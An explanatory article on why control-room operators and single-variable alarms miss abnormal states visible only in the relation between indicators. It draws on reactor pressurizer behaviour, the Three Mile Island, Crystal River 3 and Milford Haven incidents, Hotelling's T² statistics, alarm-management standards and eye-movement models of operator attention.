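# How Operators and Automatic Controllers Miss Deviations Spread Across Several Indicators

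## What a coupled deviation is and how a plant is watched

A pressurized water reactor has a pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. If the water level in the tank rises while the pressure falls, steam is probably escaping from the top, which means the reactor is losing cooling water. The level alone, however, would suggest that the reactor has plenty.

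The crew at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, faced this pair of readings in 1979. Both are indicators, which are readings that represent the state of a system. An indicator can come from a gauge, a trend line, a status light or a computer that calculates it from other measurements. Many indicators have an alarm limit, a fixed value at which an alarm sounds. A coupled deviation is an abnormal state that shows in the relation between two or more indicators, whether or not any of them has passed its limit. For example, a reactor that loses steam from the top of the pressurizer may well set off both a low-pressure alarm and a high-level alarm, and the obvious explanations for these alarms contradict each other.

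The definition isn't specific to reactors. A vessel that takes in liquid and releases none is filling up, but operators fill vessels on purpose every day, so neither the inflow nor the outflow reading looks wrong by itself.

### The reactor's two circuits

The *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training text, outlines the two separate water circuits of a pressurized water reactor. In the primary circuit, pumps push water through the reactor core, where it picks up heat, and then through thousands of narrow tubes inside the steam generators. Water in the secondary circuit flows around those tubes and boils. The steam drives the turbine, condenses, and returns to the steam generators as feedwater. The tube walls keep the two circuits apart, so the secondary side normally carries little or no radioactive material. If a tube breaks, primary water leaks into the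 secondary circuit, and signs of that one fault appear in both circuits.

A reactor still needs cooling after it is shut down. Radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off enough heat to damage it, so the core must stay under water and the steam generators still need feedwater, which an auxiliary system supplies if the main pumps stop.

The pressurizer is connected to the primary circuit by a pipe at its bottom, the surge line. Electric heaters in the tank boil water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses steam to lower it. A power-operated relief valve at the top lets steam out if the spray cannot hold the pressure down, and spring-loaded safety valves provide further protection. The released steam bubbles into a tank of water, which condenses it. The NRC calls this the pressurizer relief tank, though at Three Mile Island it was called the drain tank. Relief valves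 leak and stick, so the designers put a second, remotely operated valve, the block valve, in the same line. According to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, it is there to isolate a relief valve that leaks too much.

When the primary circuit loses pressure, emergency injection pumps start automatically and drive water from a large storage tank into the circuit. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and keeps the reactor shut down. High-pressure pumps are used for small breaks, where the pressure stays fairly high. Other pumps are used for larger breaks, as are tanks that discharge under nitrogen pressure without electricity. Operators can stop the pumps by hand, and they have a reason to if they believe the circuit is too full.

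### Why level and pressure normally move together

In normal operation, water fills the whole primary circuit except the top of the pressurizer, which holds steam. Adding water to the circuit raises the level in the pressurizer and compresses the steam, so the pressure rises too. Heating the water has the same effect because the water expands. If the water cools or leaks from a pipe in the loops, the level drops, the steam has more room, and the pressure falls.

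This makes the pressurizer level, corrected for temperature, a convenient gauge of how much water the whole circuit holds. To make that correction, one plant design described in NRC training slides raises the target level with reactor power, from about 40 to about 60 per cent of the scale. An alarm sounds when the actual level is roughly 10 points above the target. The method works only if the pressurizer holds the only steam in the circuit, a condition that is easy to forget.

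A relief valve that stays open breaks the condition, in this order:

1. Steam leaves the top of the pressurizer and the pressure falls, in the tank and in the circuit connected to it.
2. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, so the hottest water in the reactor vessel starts to boil.
3. Steam at these pressures takes up about six times the room of the same mass of water, by the NRC manual's figure. The new steam pockets push water out of the vessel and loops, up the surge line and into the pressurizer.
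4. The level rises, while the circuit as a whole goes on losing water through the valve.

From then on, the gauge still measures the pressurizer level accurately, but that level is a badly misleading guide to how much coolant is in the reactor. The falling pressure is evidence of this.

Even this pair of readings can have more than one cause. A spray valve stuck open also lowers the pressure by condensing steam and can raise the level by adding water, but no water leaves the circuit. Operators can tell the two cases apart by checking the drain tank, which grows hotter and fuller only if the relief or safety valves are passing steam. They often need a third indicator like this, perhaps on another panel, to identify a problem that the first two revealed.

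### Who watches, and what the automatic controls do

*Comparison of Mutual Awareness in Analog vs. Digital Control Rooms* (Savchenko, Medema et al., 2017) describes the usual crew of a nuclear control room as two reactor operators under one senior reactor operator. The reactor operators run the equipment, keep its readings where they should be, and are supposed to notice and respond to departures from normal. The senior operator supervises, plans, and directs the emergency procedures.

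In older control rooms, the instruments cover long wall panels, one for each major system. Operators stand at the panels and call out values, which the senior operator combines into an overall picture. Two operators can therefore each see only half of a coupled deviation. In newer rooms, each operator sits at a workstation that can display any reading, but only a few fit on the screen at once. The senior operator also can no longer tell what colleagues are doing by where they stand. Savchenko and colleagues think this weakens the crew's awareness of one another. They reviewed the literature and interviewed five experts but did not measure crew performance, so the claim is plausible but not established.

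For most of a shift, automatic controllers do the correcting. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* sets out the pressure control of one common reactor type in detail. A master controller compares the measured pressure with a setpoint, normally 2235 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig), and acts on how large the difference is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency injection if control fails. The main steps, at their nominal values, are these:

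| Pressure (psig) | Automatic action |
|---|---|
| 2385 | Reactor shuts down on high pressure |
| 2335 | Relief valves open |
| 2260 to 2310 | Spray valves move from closed to fully open |
| 2235 | Normal setpoint |
| 2220 | Variable heaters run continuously |
| 2210 | Backup heaters switch on |
| 1865 | Reactor shuts down on low pressure |
| 1807 | Emergency injection starts |

As the lower half of the table shows, every heater is already on below 2210 psig and the pressure controller can do nothing more to raise the pressure, but the automatic shutdown doesn't occur until the pressure has fallen another 345 psi. A low-pressure alarm sounds somewhere in that interval, and the crew must then find out why the pressure is falling. An interlock requires two separate pressure channels to read high before a relief valve opens automatically. This guards against a valve opening because one transmitter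 has failed, but not against a valve that opens when it should and then sticks open.

Level has its own controller. The plant continuously draws off about 75 gallons of primary water a minute for cleaning and pumps water back in, and the balance between the two flows holds the level at its target. Each controller regulates one variable, so the crew has to notice when level and pressure stop moving together.

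Once an alarm sounds, the crew turns to written procedures: one set for responding to individual alarms, another for abnormal conditions, and emergency procedures for what follows a reactor shutdown or accident. American operators are expected to follow them closely. The NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, a 2016 review of psychological research for people who estimate the risk of operator error, argues that the crew's own understanding still matters for two reasons. First, studies of working crews found that operators think ahead of the procedure, form an explanation of the event and look for the symptoms it predicts. Second, the procedure sometimes does not fit the event.

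### Four ways to miss a coupled deviation

The same review divides a crew's mental work into five functions, two of which matter here. Detecting and noticing means perceiving important information. Understanding and sensemaking means fitting separate pieces of information into a coherent account, which control-room researchers commonly call situation assessment. The NRC sorts failures of each function by three immediate causes, without estimating how often each failure happens. According to the review, almost none of the research on perception comes from nuclear plants, many of the links between working conditions and errors are the reviewers' own inferences, and the border between the two functions is blurred.

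**A relevant indicator goes unread.** An operator who follows the pressurizer level and never checks the drain tank has failed at detection. The review gives three causes: the operator does not perceive the information (a slow downward trend on a coarse scale), does not attend to it (one alarm among hundreds), or misperceives it (a stopped pump taken for a running one). It also describes overreliance on a primary indicator, where the operator trusts one reading and neglects others that would have contradicted it. The pressurizer level could easily become such an indicator.

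**The crew reads every indicator but does not combine the readings.** One operator reports a rising level, another a falling pressure, and nobody asks what could produce both. The NRC classifies this as incorrect integration, a type of sensemaking failure in which the operator has the right data, and may have the right model of the plant, but matches them incorrectly. Limited working memory is one reason. Some studies put its capacity at seven to nine chunks of information and others at about four, and a crew handling an upset has to keep track of many more than four things.

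**The crew combines the readings into a wrong explanation.** Suppose the operators attribute the falling pressure to cooling after the shutdown and the rising level to too much injected water. This explains both readings and leads them to cut the injection. The review calls this an incorrect frame, a term it takes from the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues. They define a frame as the story or mental model that a person uses to explain the data and to decide which data to look for next. The second use matters most for coupled deviations, because a crew convinced that the circuit is overfull has little reason to look at the drain tank and is therefore likely to miss evidence against its explanation. In a real event these failures will often be hard to tell apart.

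**An instrument or an automatic controller hides the change.** The review describes a case at Crystal River 3, a reactor in Florida, where a pressurizer spray valve stuck open while the crew was raising power after a shutdown. The pressure slowly fell, but the control-room indication showed the valve closed. The operators could not find the cause, and their procedures did not prompt them to check that the spray valves were shut. They raised the reactor's power further, hoping to raise the pressure. After the reactor shut down automatically, they temporarily bypassed some of its safety systems. The event ended when a senior shift superintendent considered what could cause a pressure loss and closed an isolation valve in the spray line.

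A false valve light fits the review's remaining cause of failed sensemaking, incorrect data, which includes information that is faulty before it reaches anyone. But the NRC narrowed its literature search by assuming that operators always know what to monitor, that a correctly perceived cue carries no uncertainty, and that training and procedures are adequate for a full assessment of the plant. It acknowledges that detection may need additional explanations where these assumptions don't hold. Crystal River 3 is such a case, so the framework is weakest where the instruments are in doubt.

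Concealment by a controller fits even less well, because every instrument may be correct. According to the NRC systems manual, many plants deliberately run some backup heaters all the time and keep the spray valves partly open to balance them. If a little steam began to leak from the top of such a pressurizer, the controller would close the spray valves slightly and the pressure would stay at 2235 psig. The change would show up in the position of the spray valves, which few people would think of using to detect a leak.

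Crews also catch a false indicator by comparing it with others. In an example from the NRC, operators who notice that a miscalibrated level gauge does not behave as they would expect from the other readings can still work out the real level.

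## Why alarms on single indicators miss joint deviations

An ordinary alarm compares one reading only with its own limit. A large plant may have thousands of these alarms and still not monitor how its readings relate to each other. Plotting two readings against each other shows how much these alarms can miss.

### The box and the ellipse

Suppose a plot shows the pressurizer's level on the horizontal axis and its pressure on the vertical, with one dot for each minute of normal running. The high and low alarm limits for level are two vertical lines, and those for pressure are two horizontal lines. The four lines form a box, and no alarm sounds while the current dot stays inside it.

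Level and pressure usually rise and fall together, so the dots form a thin ellipse running from the lower left of the box, where both are low, to the upper right, where both are high. The other two corners stay nearly empty. A relief valve that sticks open moves the dot towards the lower right corner, where level is high and pressure is low, and the dot can leave the ellipse long before it leaves the box.

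*Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on quality control, draws the same picture for two negatively correlated measurements, where one tends to fall as the other rises. The ellipse then tilts the other way, and the suspicious corners are those where both readings are high or both are low. JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart*, a teaching page from a maker of statistics software, uses 100 observations of two variables with a correlation of about 0.8. (A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relation.) One observation looks normal on each variable's own chart but stands well apart from the rest on a plot of both variables.

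### Measuring the distance from normal

*Multivariate Control Charts Scenarios* defines Hotelling's T-squared (T²) as the squared standardized distance of a set of readings from their target, with allowance for how the readings vary together. With two indicators, all points with the same T² lie on one ellipse around the target, so a limit on T² forms an ellipse, whereas separate upper and lower limits on each indicator form a box.

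For two readings the calculation is short. First standardize each one: subtract its normal average and divide by its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely it scatters. The results are z1 and z2, and a value of +2 means two standard deviations above normal. With ρ for the correlation between them,

T² = (z1² − 2ρ·z1·z2 + z2²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.9, which makes the denominator 0.19. If both readings are at +2, the numerator is 4 − 7.2 + 4 = 0.8, and T² is 4.2. If one is at +2 and the other at −2, the middle term changes sign, so the numerator becomes 15.2 and T² is 80.

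Engineers often place control limits at three standard deviations either side of the average. A normally distributed reading crosses these "three-sigma" limits by chance 0.27 per cent of the time. For two readings, the T² limit with the same false-alarm rate is 11.8 if the averages, standard deviations and correlation are known exactly. When engineers estimate these from a sample of past data, they take the limit from the F distribution instead, and it is somewhat higher.

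| Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Three-sigma alarms | T² | Over the T² limit of 11.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | None | 4.2 | No |
| +2 | −2 | None | 80 | Yes |
| +0.8 | −0.8 | None | 12.8 | Yes |
| +3.2 | +3.2 | Both | 10.8 | No |

The first two rows are identical as far as separate alarms go. Rewriting the formula in terms of the sum and the difference of the readings shows why T² separates them so sharply:

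T² = (z1 + z2)² / (2(1 + ρ)) + (z1 − z2)² / (2(1 − ρ))

When two readings normally move together, the difference between them is almost constant. At a correlation of 0.9, the difference between two standardized readings has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Readings of +2 and −2 differ by 4, about nine times that, so although each reading is only mildly unusual, the gap between them practically never occurs in normal running. In the third row, the readings are less than one standard deviation from normal, too small a deviation to attract attention, but T² is still over its limit.

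The ellipse at this limit covers about 45 per cent of the area of the three-sigma box. So in more than half of the box, the pair of readings is abnormal but neither reading sets off its own alarm. At a correlation of 0.99, the ellipse covers only about 15 per cent of the box.

The last row shows why a plant that adopts T² still needs separate limits. Two readings that rise together along the ellipse can each cross their own limits before T² crosses its limit, and a vessel is in danger above its maximum safe pressure whatever its level. T² also depends on the correlation staying the same. During a start-up, or after an operator switches a controller to manual, level and pressure may be related quite differently, and a T² based on steady running would then give false alarms. Because T² is a single number, it doesn't identify the fault. *Multivariate Control Charts Scenarios* describes a T²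 signal as the start of the investigation into causes.

### Why tighter limits do not solve the problem

Tightening the separate alarms enough to catch readings of +2 and −2 would cause too many false alarms in a control room. Each limit would have to be just inside two standard deviations, and about 4.6 per cent of normal readings fall outside two standard deviations. That rate might be bearable for one indicator, but a control room has many indicators, each adding its own false alarms.

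Even three-sigma limits produce frequent false alarms when there are many indicators. One indicator stays within its limits in 99.73 per cent of normal samples. If 100 indicators vary independently, all of them stay within limits in about 76 per cent of normal samples (0.9973^100), and the other 24 per cent contain at least one false alarm. With one sample a minute, the crew would get a false alarm about every four minutes. With limits at two standard deviations, 99 per cent of normal samples would contain one. Limits tight enough to catch the pair at +0.8 and −0.8 would be unusable, because they would trip on 42 per cent of normal readings from every indicator.

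These figures are only a guide to real plants. Engineers base many alarm limits on equipment ratings or the time an operator needs to respond, so the limits may be much wider than three standard deviations. Real indicators are also correlated, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm in a sample, but the false alarms that do occur tend to come in bunches.

If there are too many false alarms, engineers can widen the limits. With 100 independent indicators, they would need limits at about 4.2 standard deviations to bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 0.27 per cent. Readings of +4 and −4 would then raise no alarm, despite a T² of 320. *Multivariate Control Charts* explains that separate charts for correlated measurements already miss real changes, and that widening their limits makes them even less sensitive.

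Writing an alarm for every pair of indicators is also impractical. A hundred indicators make 4,950 pairs, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent each, an average of 13 pair alarms would sound in every normal sample. Engineers can write such alarms for a few combinations they already know to be dangerous. T² can cover all the readings with one limit, but the operator then has to work out which of them caused the signal.

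Designers usually accept false alarms to avoid missing real events. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) reviews work across several industries and concludes that alarm systems therefore tend to produce too many false positives, which add to operators' workload and lead them to stop taking alarms seriously. The paper distinguishes false alarms, where the event is not real, from nuisance alarms, where the event may be real but the alarm does not help the operator. It lists tightly coupled equipment as one common cause of nuisance alarms.

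### One fault, hundreds of alarms: Milford Haven

Coupling can therefore cause a fault to trigger too many alarms as well as too few. If a pump stops, the flow through it drops, the tank upstream fills, the tank downstream empties, and temperatures drift in any equipment that relied on the flow. Each of these readings has its own limit, so the crew may get a dozen accurate alarms and still have to work out that a single pump caused them all.

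The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, exploded on 24 July 1994 after an electrical storm that morning had upset several of its units. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated and described the sequence in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a process vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. When the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. The flare system could not handle that much liquid, and an outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached a source of ignition, and exploded some five hours after the first disturbance.

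The operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, according to Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021) in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*. That is one every 2.4 seconds, which hardly leaves an operator time to read an alarm, let alone consider how it relates to the previous one. This was an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them.

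Priorities should have helped operators sort the alarms, but 87 per cent of the alarms configured in the refinery's system had high priority. Heinrich and colleagues apply HSE's figure to the alarms active during the 11 minutes, but it describes how engineers had set up the whole system. The engineers had therefore made the priorities nearly useless long before the storm, and this would have become clear in any large upset.

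HSE faults the screens as well as the alarms, because the graphics didn't give the operators an overview of the process. The danger lay in the relation between two flows, since liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving. Operators couldn't see this directly from separate alarms for high level, high pressure and high flow, however many there were. A running comparison of measured inflow and outflow could have revealed it, even with the false valve indication, if the flow meters were working. An operator could in principle have done the subtraction by hand, but would have needed to suspect that vessel, find both readings and ignore the alarms for long enough to compare them.

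The flood of alarms was one of several causes of the explosion. HSE also found inadequate maintenance of plant and instruments, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down. The staff might have kept it running even with ten alarms instead of 275.

### How many alarms are too many

According to Emerson (2016), a supplier of control systems, the first widely circulated benchmarks for alarm systems came in 1999 in EEMUA 191, a guide published by an industry body, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). The guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA, 2024). *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (Plant & Works Engineering, 2024) reports that this edition has a new structure, terms that match the latest standards, and added material on remote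 sites.

The corresponding American standard is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA). ISA first published it in 2009 and revised it in 2016 as *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*. The standard treats alarm management as a cycle of activities, from choosing alarms to monitoring and auditing them. ISA has since started a third revision.

Engineers have long used two targets from the earlier EEMUA editions: an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Similarly, under ISA-18.2, a period has counted as a flood when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Milford Haven's rate was about 25 times that threshold. Heinrich and colleagues cite EEMUA's recommendation that 5 per cent of alarms be high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent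 low, which is close to the reverse of what the refinery had.

These targets all concern the number of alarms and how engineers rank them. They help against alarm floods but don't address the empty corners of the box, so a plant can meet every target and still have no alarm for readings of +2 and −2 together. If the alarm rate falls from one audit to the next, the system may well have improved, but the rate alone doesn't show whether there were fewer useless alarms or fewer useful ones.

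### Experiments with fewer alarms

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested whether reducing alarms helps people respond correctly. Their 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The analysis covers 87 of them, in four groups of 21 to 23. The first group saw all the alarms and had procedures on paper. The second also had paper procedures, but used a "rationalized" alarm system, from which the experimenters had removed non-critical alarms. The third had the reduced alarms and procedures on screen. The fourth had the same setup as the third, plus an AI decision aid that detected the fault early and displayed its likely consequences and a short list of recovery steps.

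The volunteers faced three faults. Two were in a methanol tank, where nitrogen has to replace the methanol that pumps draw out. If the nitrogen stops and the pumping continues, the tank's pressure falls. The third was a cooling-water fault that produced an alarm flood and could overheat the reactor. The operator could not repair it from the control room and had to hold the reactor's temperature down for 18 minutes. The experimenters assumed that a colleague in the plant would have fixed the fault by then.

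Filtering the alarms made no significant difference to errors with the tank faults. In the flood, the group with filtered alarms and paper procedures made significantly fewer errors than the group with all the alarms (p = 0.034; a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if the filter had no effect). An error here meant that the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm.

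This result is tentative. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The filtered group also did worse on one measure, the accuracy of its control settings (p = 0.008). Its "response times" were longer, but that looks like a success, because Amazu and colleagues define the measure in this scenario as how long the operator lasted before the temperature spiked. They nevertheless treat the longer times as a drawback.

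They then built two statistical models to predict failure from the simulator's logs. One was a Bayesian network, which represents how the variables depend on one another, and the other was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables to estimate the odds of failure. The table gives each model's estimated chance of success in the flood.

| Support in the flood scenario | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
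|---|---|---|
| All alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures, AI aid | 31% | 45% |

Both models rank the unfiltered system last, but they rank the others differently. The regression's upward order may be partly an artefact, because coding the type of support as a single number from 1 to 4 pushes the estimates towards a steady rise. Direct comparisons between groups don't settle the order either. The AI aid made people much faster with the two tank faults, but in the flood its users did not make significantly fewer errors than the group with on-screen procedures alone (p = 0.176).

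In the network, the number of alarms was the best single predictor of error. This doesn't prove that alarms cause errors, because an operator who takes a wrong action also sets off more alarms. The flood scenario was also the hardest of the three, so it produced both many alarms and many errors. Reaction time, the time an operator took to switch a failed controller to manual, didn't predict error in either model. In the regression, people who opened more of the plant's displays failed less often (p = 0.008). That fits the idea that checking more of the plant helps more than reacting quickly, though it's a correlation among students on one simulator.

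The experiment is much more relevant to alarm floods than to deviations that trigger no alarm. Every fault in it set off an alarm, so it cannot show how well the same people would have done if two readings had drifted apart while each stayed within its limits.

Herdt and colleagues tried a gentler way to reduce alarms. They reasoned that an alarm the operator already expects carries little information, and that its sound and flash only interrupt other work. In their experiment, 24 engineering students watched video clips of a simulated plant and predicted which reading would set off an alarm within four seconds. At the same time, they had to keep the level of a feedwater tank on another screen between 20 and 60 per cent. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. If a student's gaze had settled on a reading at least twice shortly before its alarm, and the reading also met a condition such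 as being close to its limit, the software muted the sound and replaced the yellow highlight with a yellow outline.

The students liked this better than ordinary alarms, but they did not control the tank significantly better with it (p = 0.263). The eye tracker had some success in detecting when students expected an alarm. The odds that the software had softened an alarm were nearly four times as high when the student had predicted the alarm correctly.

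In a coupled deviation, operators can still need an alarm they expect. A crew may see the pressurizer level rising and expect the high-level alarm, and see the pressure falling and expect the low-pressure alarm, without asking how both can happen at once. Software that softened both alarms because someone had looked at both readings would remove the last prompt to ask. Herdt and colleagues did not test this case, and their participants had little or no experience of running a plant, so it is unclear how often this would matter.

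### What suppression and grouping can hide

Most alarm reduction in working plants uses simpler tools. iTeh Standards' *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, a summary of the international standard IEC 62682, lists several. A deadband keeps an alarm from switching on and off while a reading hovers at its limit. For example, a high-level alarm that sounds at 70 per cent might clear only below 68. A delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed past its limit for some seconds. Suppression logic switches an alarm off when it would be meaningless, as with a low-flow alarm on a pump that the crew has stopped on purpose. ISA advises that basic methods usually bring significant improvement, and treats more advanced ones as an option where the basic ones fall short.

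In one study that Herdt and colleagues review, fault trees, which trace a failure back through its possible causes, were used to cut the alarms on helicopter flights by 80 per cent. In an industrial plant, researchers analysed which alarms preceded and predicted others, and found that alarms on two main readings would have been enough during a three-day flood of alarms. An operator who gets two alarms instead of a continuous stream has a real chance to think about what connects them.

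Deadbands and short delays carry little risk, since they mostly remove repeats and momentary blips. Suppression by plant state is riskier, because somebody has to decide in advance which alarms each state makes meaningless. For example, designers might reasonably suppress a reactor's low-pressure alarm for a few minutes after a shutdown, because pressure normally drops then as the water cools and shrinks. If the relief valve sticks open during that period, the crew gets a high-level alarm without the low-pressure alarm that would have been evidence that the circuit was not overfull.

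Grouping alarms can also hide a coupled deviation. The usual method is to search past data for alarms that occur together and merge them. Herdt and colleagues describe this as possible without losing any information about the plant's state, and that may be true for the faults in the past data. But a coupled deviation often breaks the usual pattern. If two alarms have always sounded together and then only one sounds, the missing alarm is the evidence, and a merged message hides its absence. Merging can also hide the direction of each change. The message "pressurizer abnormal" would cover both a leak in the loops and an open valve at the top, though the level falls in one case and rises in the other.

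Letting operators adjust the alarms avoids some of this, because they know what the plant is doing at the time. But it also gives them more work, and Herdt and colleagues cite studies in which it sometimes led to more missed events. Ranking alarms by priority is safer in one respect, because every alarm stays in the system, but it depends on engineers being willing to call most alarms low priority. A grouped display can also keep the original alarms, with their times and directions, in a list behind the merged message. The operator then has to open the list to find the contradiction, and may not have time during an alarm flood.

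## How operators choose which indicators to look at

When no alarm sounds, a crew can find a coupled deviation only by looking at both readings close enough together in time to compare them. A control room has far more readings than anyone can keep in view, and people see fine detail only in the small central part of the visual field, so operators have to choose where to look. Researchers have been modelling that choice since the 1950s.

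### Gauges that change quickly

John Senders, who did much of the early work, assumed that people look at an instrument when they become too unsure of what it reads. Their uncertainty grows after each look because the needle moves and they forget. Senders, Elkind and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation for NASA in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966).

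The main rule for how often to look at an indicator comes from communication theory. If a signal has no fluctuations faster than W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct it. If a level takes at least ten minutes to rise and fall again, an operator needs to look at it every five minutes. For a flow that can do the same in one minute, the operator needs to look every 30 seconds.

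Each look also takes time, and more of it if the observer has to read the gauge precisely. The share of an observer's time that one gauge takes up is

T = 2W × (K·log₂(A/E) + C)

Here A is the typical size of the gauge's swings, E is the reading error the task allows, K is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information, and C is the time needed to move the eyes. Senders and colleagues consider 0.2 seconds reasonable for K and 0.1 seconds for C. With those values, a gauge with a W of 0.1, read to within an eighth of its typical swing, takes 14 per cent of the observer's time, so seven such gauges take nearly all of it. Most readings in a process plant change far more slowly, but there are hundreds of them.

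To test the rule, Senders and colleagues trained people for about ten hours to watch six dials and press a switch whenever a needle passed a limit. The dials' maximum frequencies ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second, and a film camera recorded where the observers looked. The three observers with usable recordings looked more often at faster dials, but the difference was smaller than predicted, with a fitted slope of 1.34 instead of 2. According to the theory, they needed to look at the slowest dial about every 17 seconds, but they looked about every 4.5 seconds. They looked at the fastest dial slightly less often than needed. Forgetting may explain the extra looks at slow dials. The signals were also fairly predictable, and when the team switched to more random ones, the slope moved closer to 2, although they had analysed data from only two observers by then.

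Perhaps the most useful result for control rooms came when one observer's fastest dial stopped working during the recording. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second, and not at all in the tenth. Ignoring a dead dial was reasonable, but many of the gauges that matter most in an accident hardly move for months, and an operator could learn to ignore them in the same way.

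Senders and colleagues also noticed that most operators check whether a signal is within its limits rather than trying to reconstruct it, so a reading near a limit deserves another look sooner than one near its average. In one version of their theory, the observer looks again when the signal is most likely to be past its limit. If the last reading was some fraction of the way from the average to the limit, this happens when the correlation between that reading and the current one has dropped to the same fraction. If the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of ten minutes, a reading halfway to its limit needs another look after about seven minutes, and one nine-tenths of the way there after about one minute.

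An operator who followed this rule would anticipate single alarms well but would still miss deviations that don't trigger any single alarm. With limits at three standard deviations, the operator would go about 13 minutes without reading the abnormal pair at +0.8 and −0.8.

### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Operators choose which gauge to look at partly by how fast it changes. Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, repeated the six-dial experiment with modern eye-tracking equipment and closely reproduced Senders's results. Where the observers looked also depended on how conspicuous a dial's movements were and how much effort it took to scan the whole display.

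The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues had already put these influences into one model, called SEEV after its four terms. A common form is

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) stands for how likely a person is to look at area A, which might be a gauge, a screen or a window. The capital letters describe the area:

- **Salience (S)** is how strongly the area stands out physically, through brightness, colour, movement or sound.
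- **Effort (EF)** is the cost of getting there from wherever the person is looking now. It is subtracted, and it grows with distance, especially if the person has to turn their head.
- **Expectancy (EX)** is how likely the person thinks it is that the area will show something new. Modellers usually base it on how often the area changes, so Senders's rule survives in this term.
- **Value (V)** is how much the information matters to the task.

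The lower-case letters are weights. The sum is a score rather than a true probability, and modellers can turn the scores into shares of attention by dividing each by their total.

Suppose an operator is watching the feedwater flow, which changes constantly, and the drain tank's temperature gauge, which could reveal an open relief valve, is on a panel across the room. With all the weights set to 1 and invented scores from 0 to 3, the model gives:

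| Gauge | S | EF | EX | V | Score | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater flow | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 70% |
| Drain tank temperature | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The drain tank gauge has a higher value than the flow gauge but gets less than half as many looks. Moving it next to the flow gauge would remove the effort of looking across to it and raise its share to 42 per cent. Some versions of the model multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them, which lowers the distant gauge's share to 20 per cent. In those versions, a gauge's importance does not increase its share if nobody expects the gauge to change.

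Finding information can take considerable effort in a real control room. In *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) recorded the gaze of Australian electricity market operators, who each have seven screens. The operators had arranged their applications for normal operation. When something unexpected happened, they had to look back and forth between distant screens much more often and search manually through hundreds of documents for the right procedure.

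SEEV predicts ordinary scanning quite well. Wickens, Sebok and Bzost report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and where pilots looked in a realistic simulated Boeing 747 cockpit. Most of a pilot's looks are routine, so a model can match the overall pattern without predicting much about whether the pilot will notice a rare fault. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) addressed rare events with an extended model of noticing, which they compared with 25 studies of pilots who missed unexpected events. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that whether anyone notices an alert depends on the pilot's or operator's task and the rest of the display, as well as on how bright the alert is.

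### When two gauges move together

Both models represent each gauge separately. Senders and colleagues add up the workload from each gauge to get the total, and they assume that gauges are uncorrelated when they model how gauges compete for attention. SEEV gives each area its own score and has no term for pairs of areas. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe NASA software that uses SEEV to simulate where operators look. A designer who tested a control panel with such a model could find out whether operators would look at the level and the pressure often enough, but not whether they would compare the two readings.

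Operators can save time by checking a gauge less often when it normally moves with another. If the correlation is 0.9 and the first gauge is at +2 standard deviations, an operator can expect the second to be at about +1.8, give or take 0.44, which is less than half the usual uncertainty. This works only while the two gauges still move together. If the second is at −2, an operator who skipped it has missed the only evidence of a fault.

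SEEV could allow for this by raising the value of the second gauge when the relation breaks. But an operator has to suspect the break before valuing the gauge more, and would usually need to read the gauge to suspect it.

Senders and colleagues had five practised observers monitor six dials, two of which were correlated. One of the pair showed a signal with a maximum frequency of 0.20 cycles per second. The other showed a mixture of that signal and a slower one, which gave the two dials a correlation of 0.9. Four of the observers never realized that the dials were related, and the fifth noticed during his first session. As a group, they spent only about 7 per cent less time on the pair than expected for two independent dials.

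The delay between looks may be why so few noticed. On average, the observers returned to one dial every 2.5 seconds and to the other every 4.5 seconds, while the faster signal could complete a whole swing in five seconds. By the time an observer looked at the second needle, the first had often moved. A plant's levels and pressures usually drift more slowly, which should make them easier to compare unless the operator waits proportionally longer between looks.

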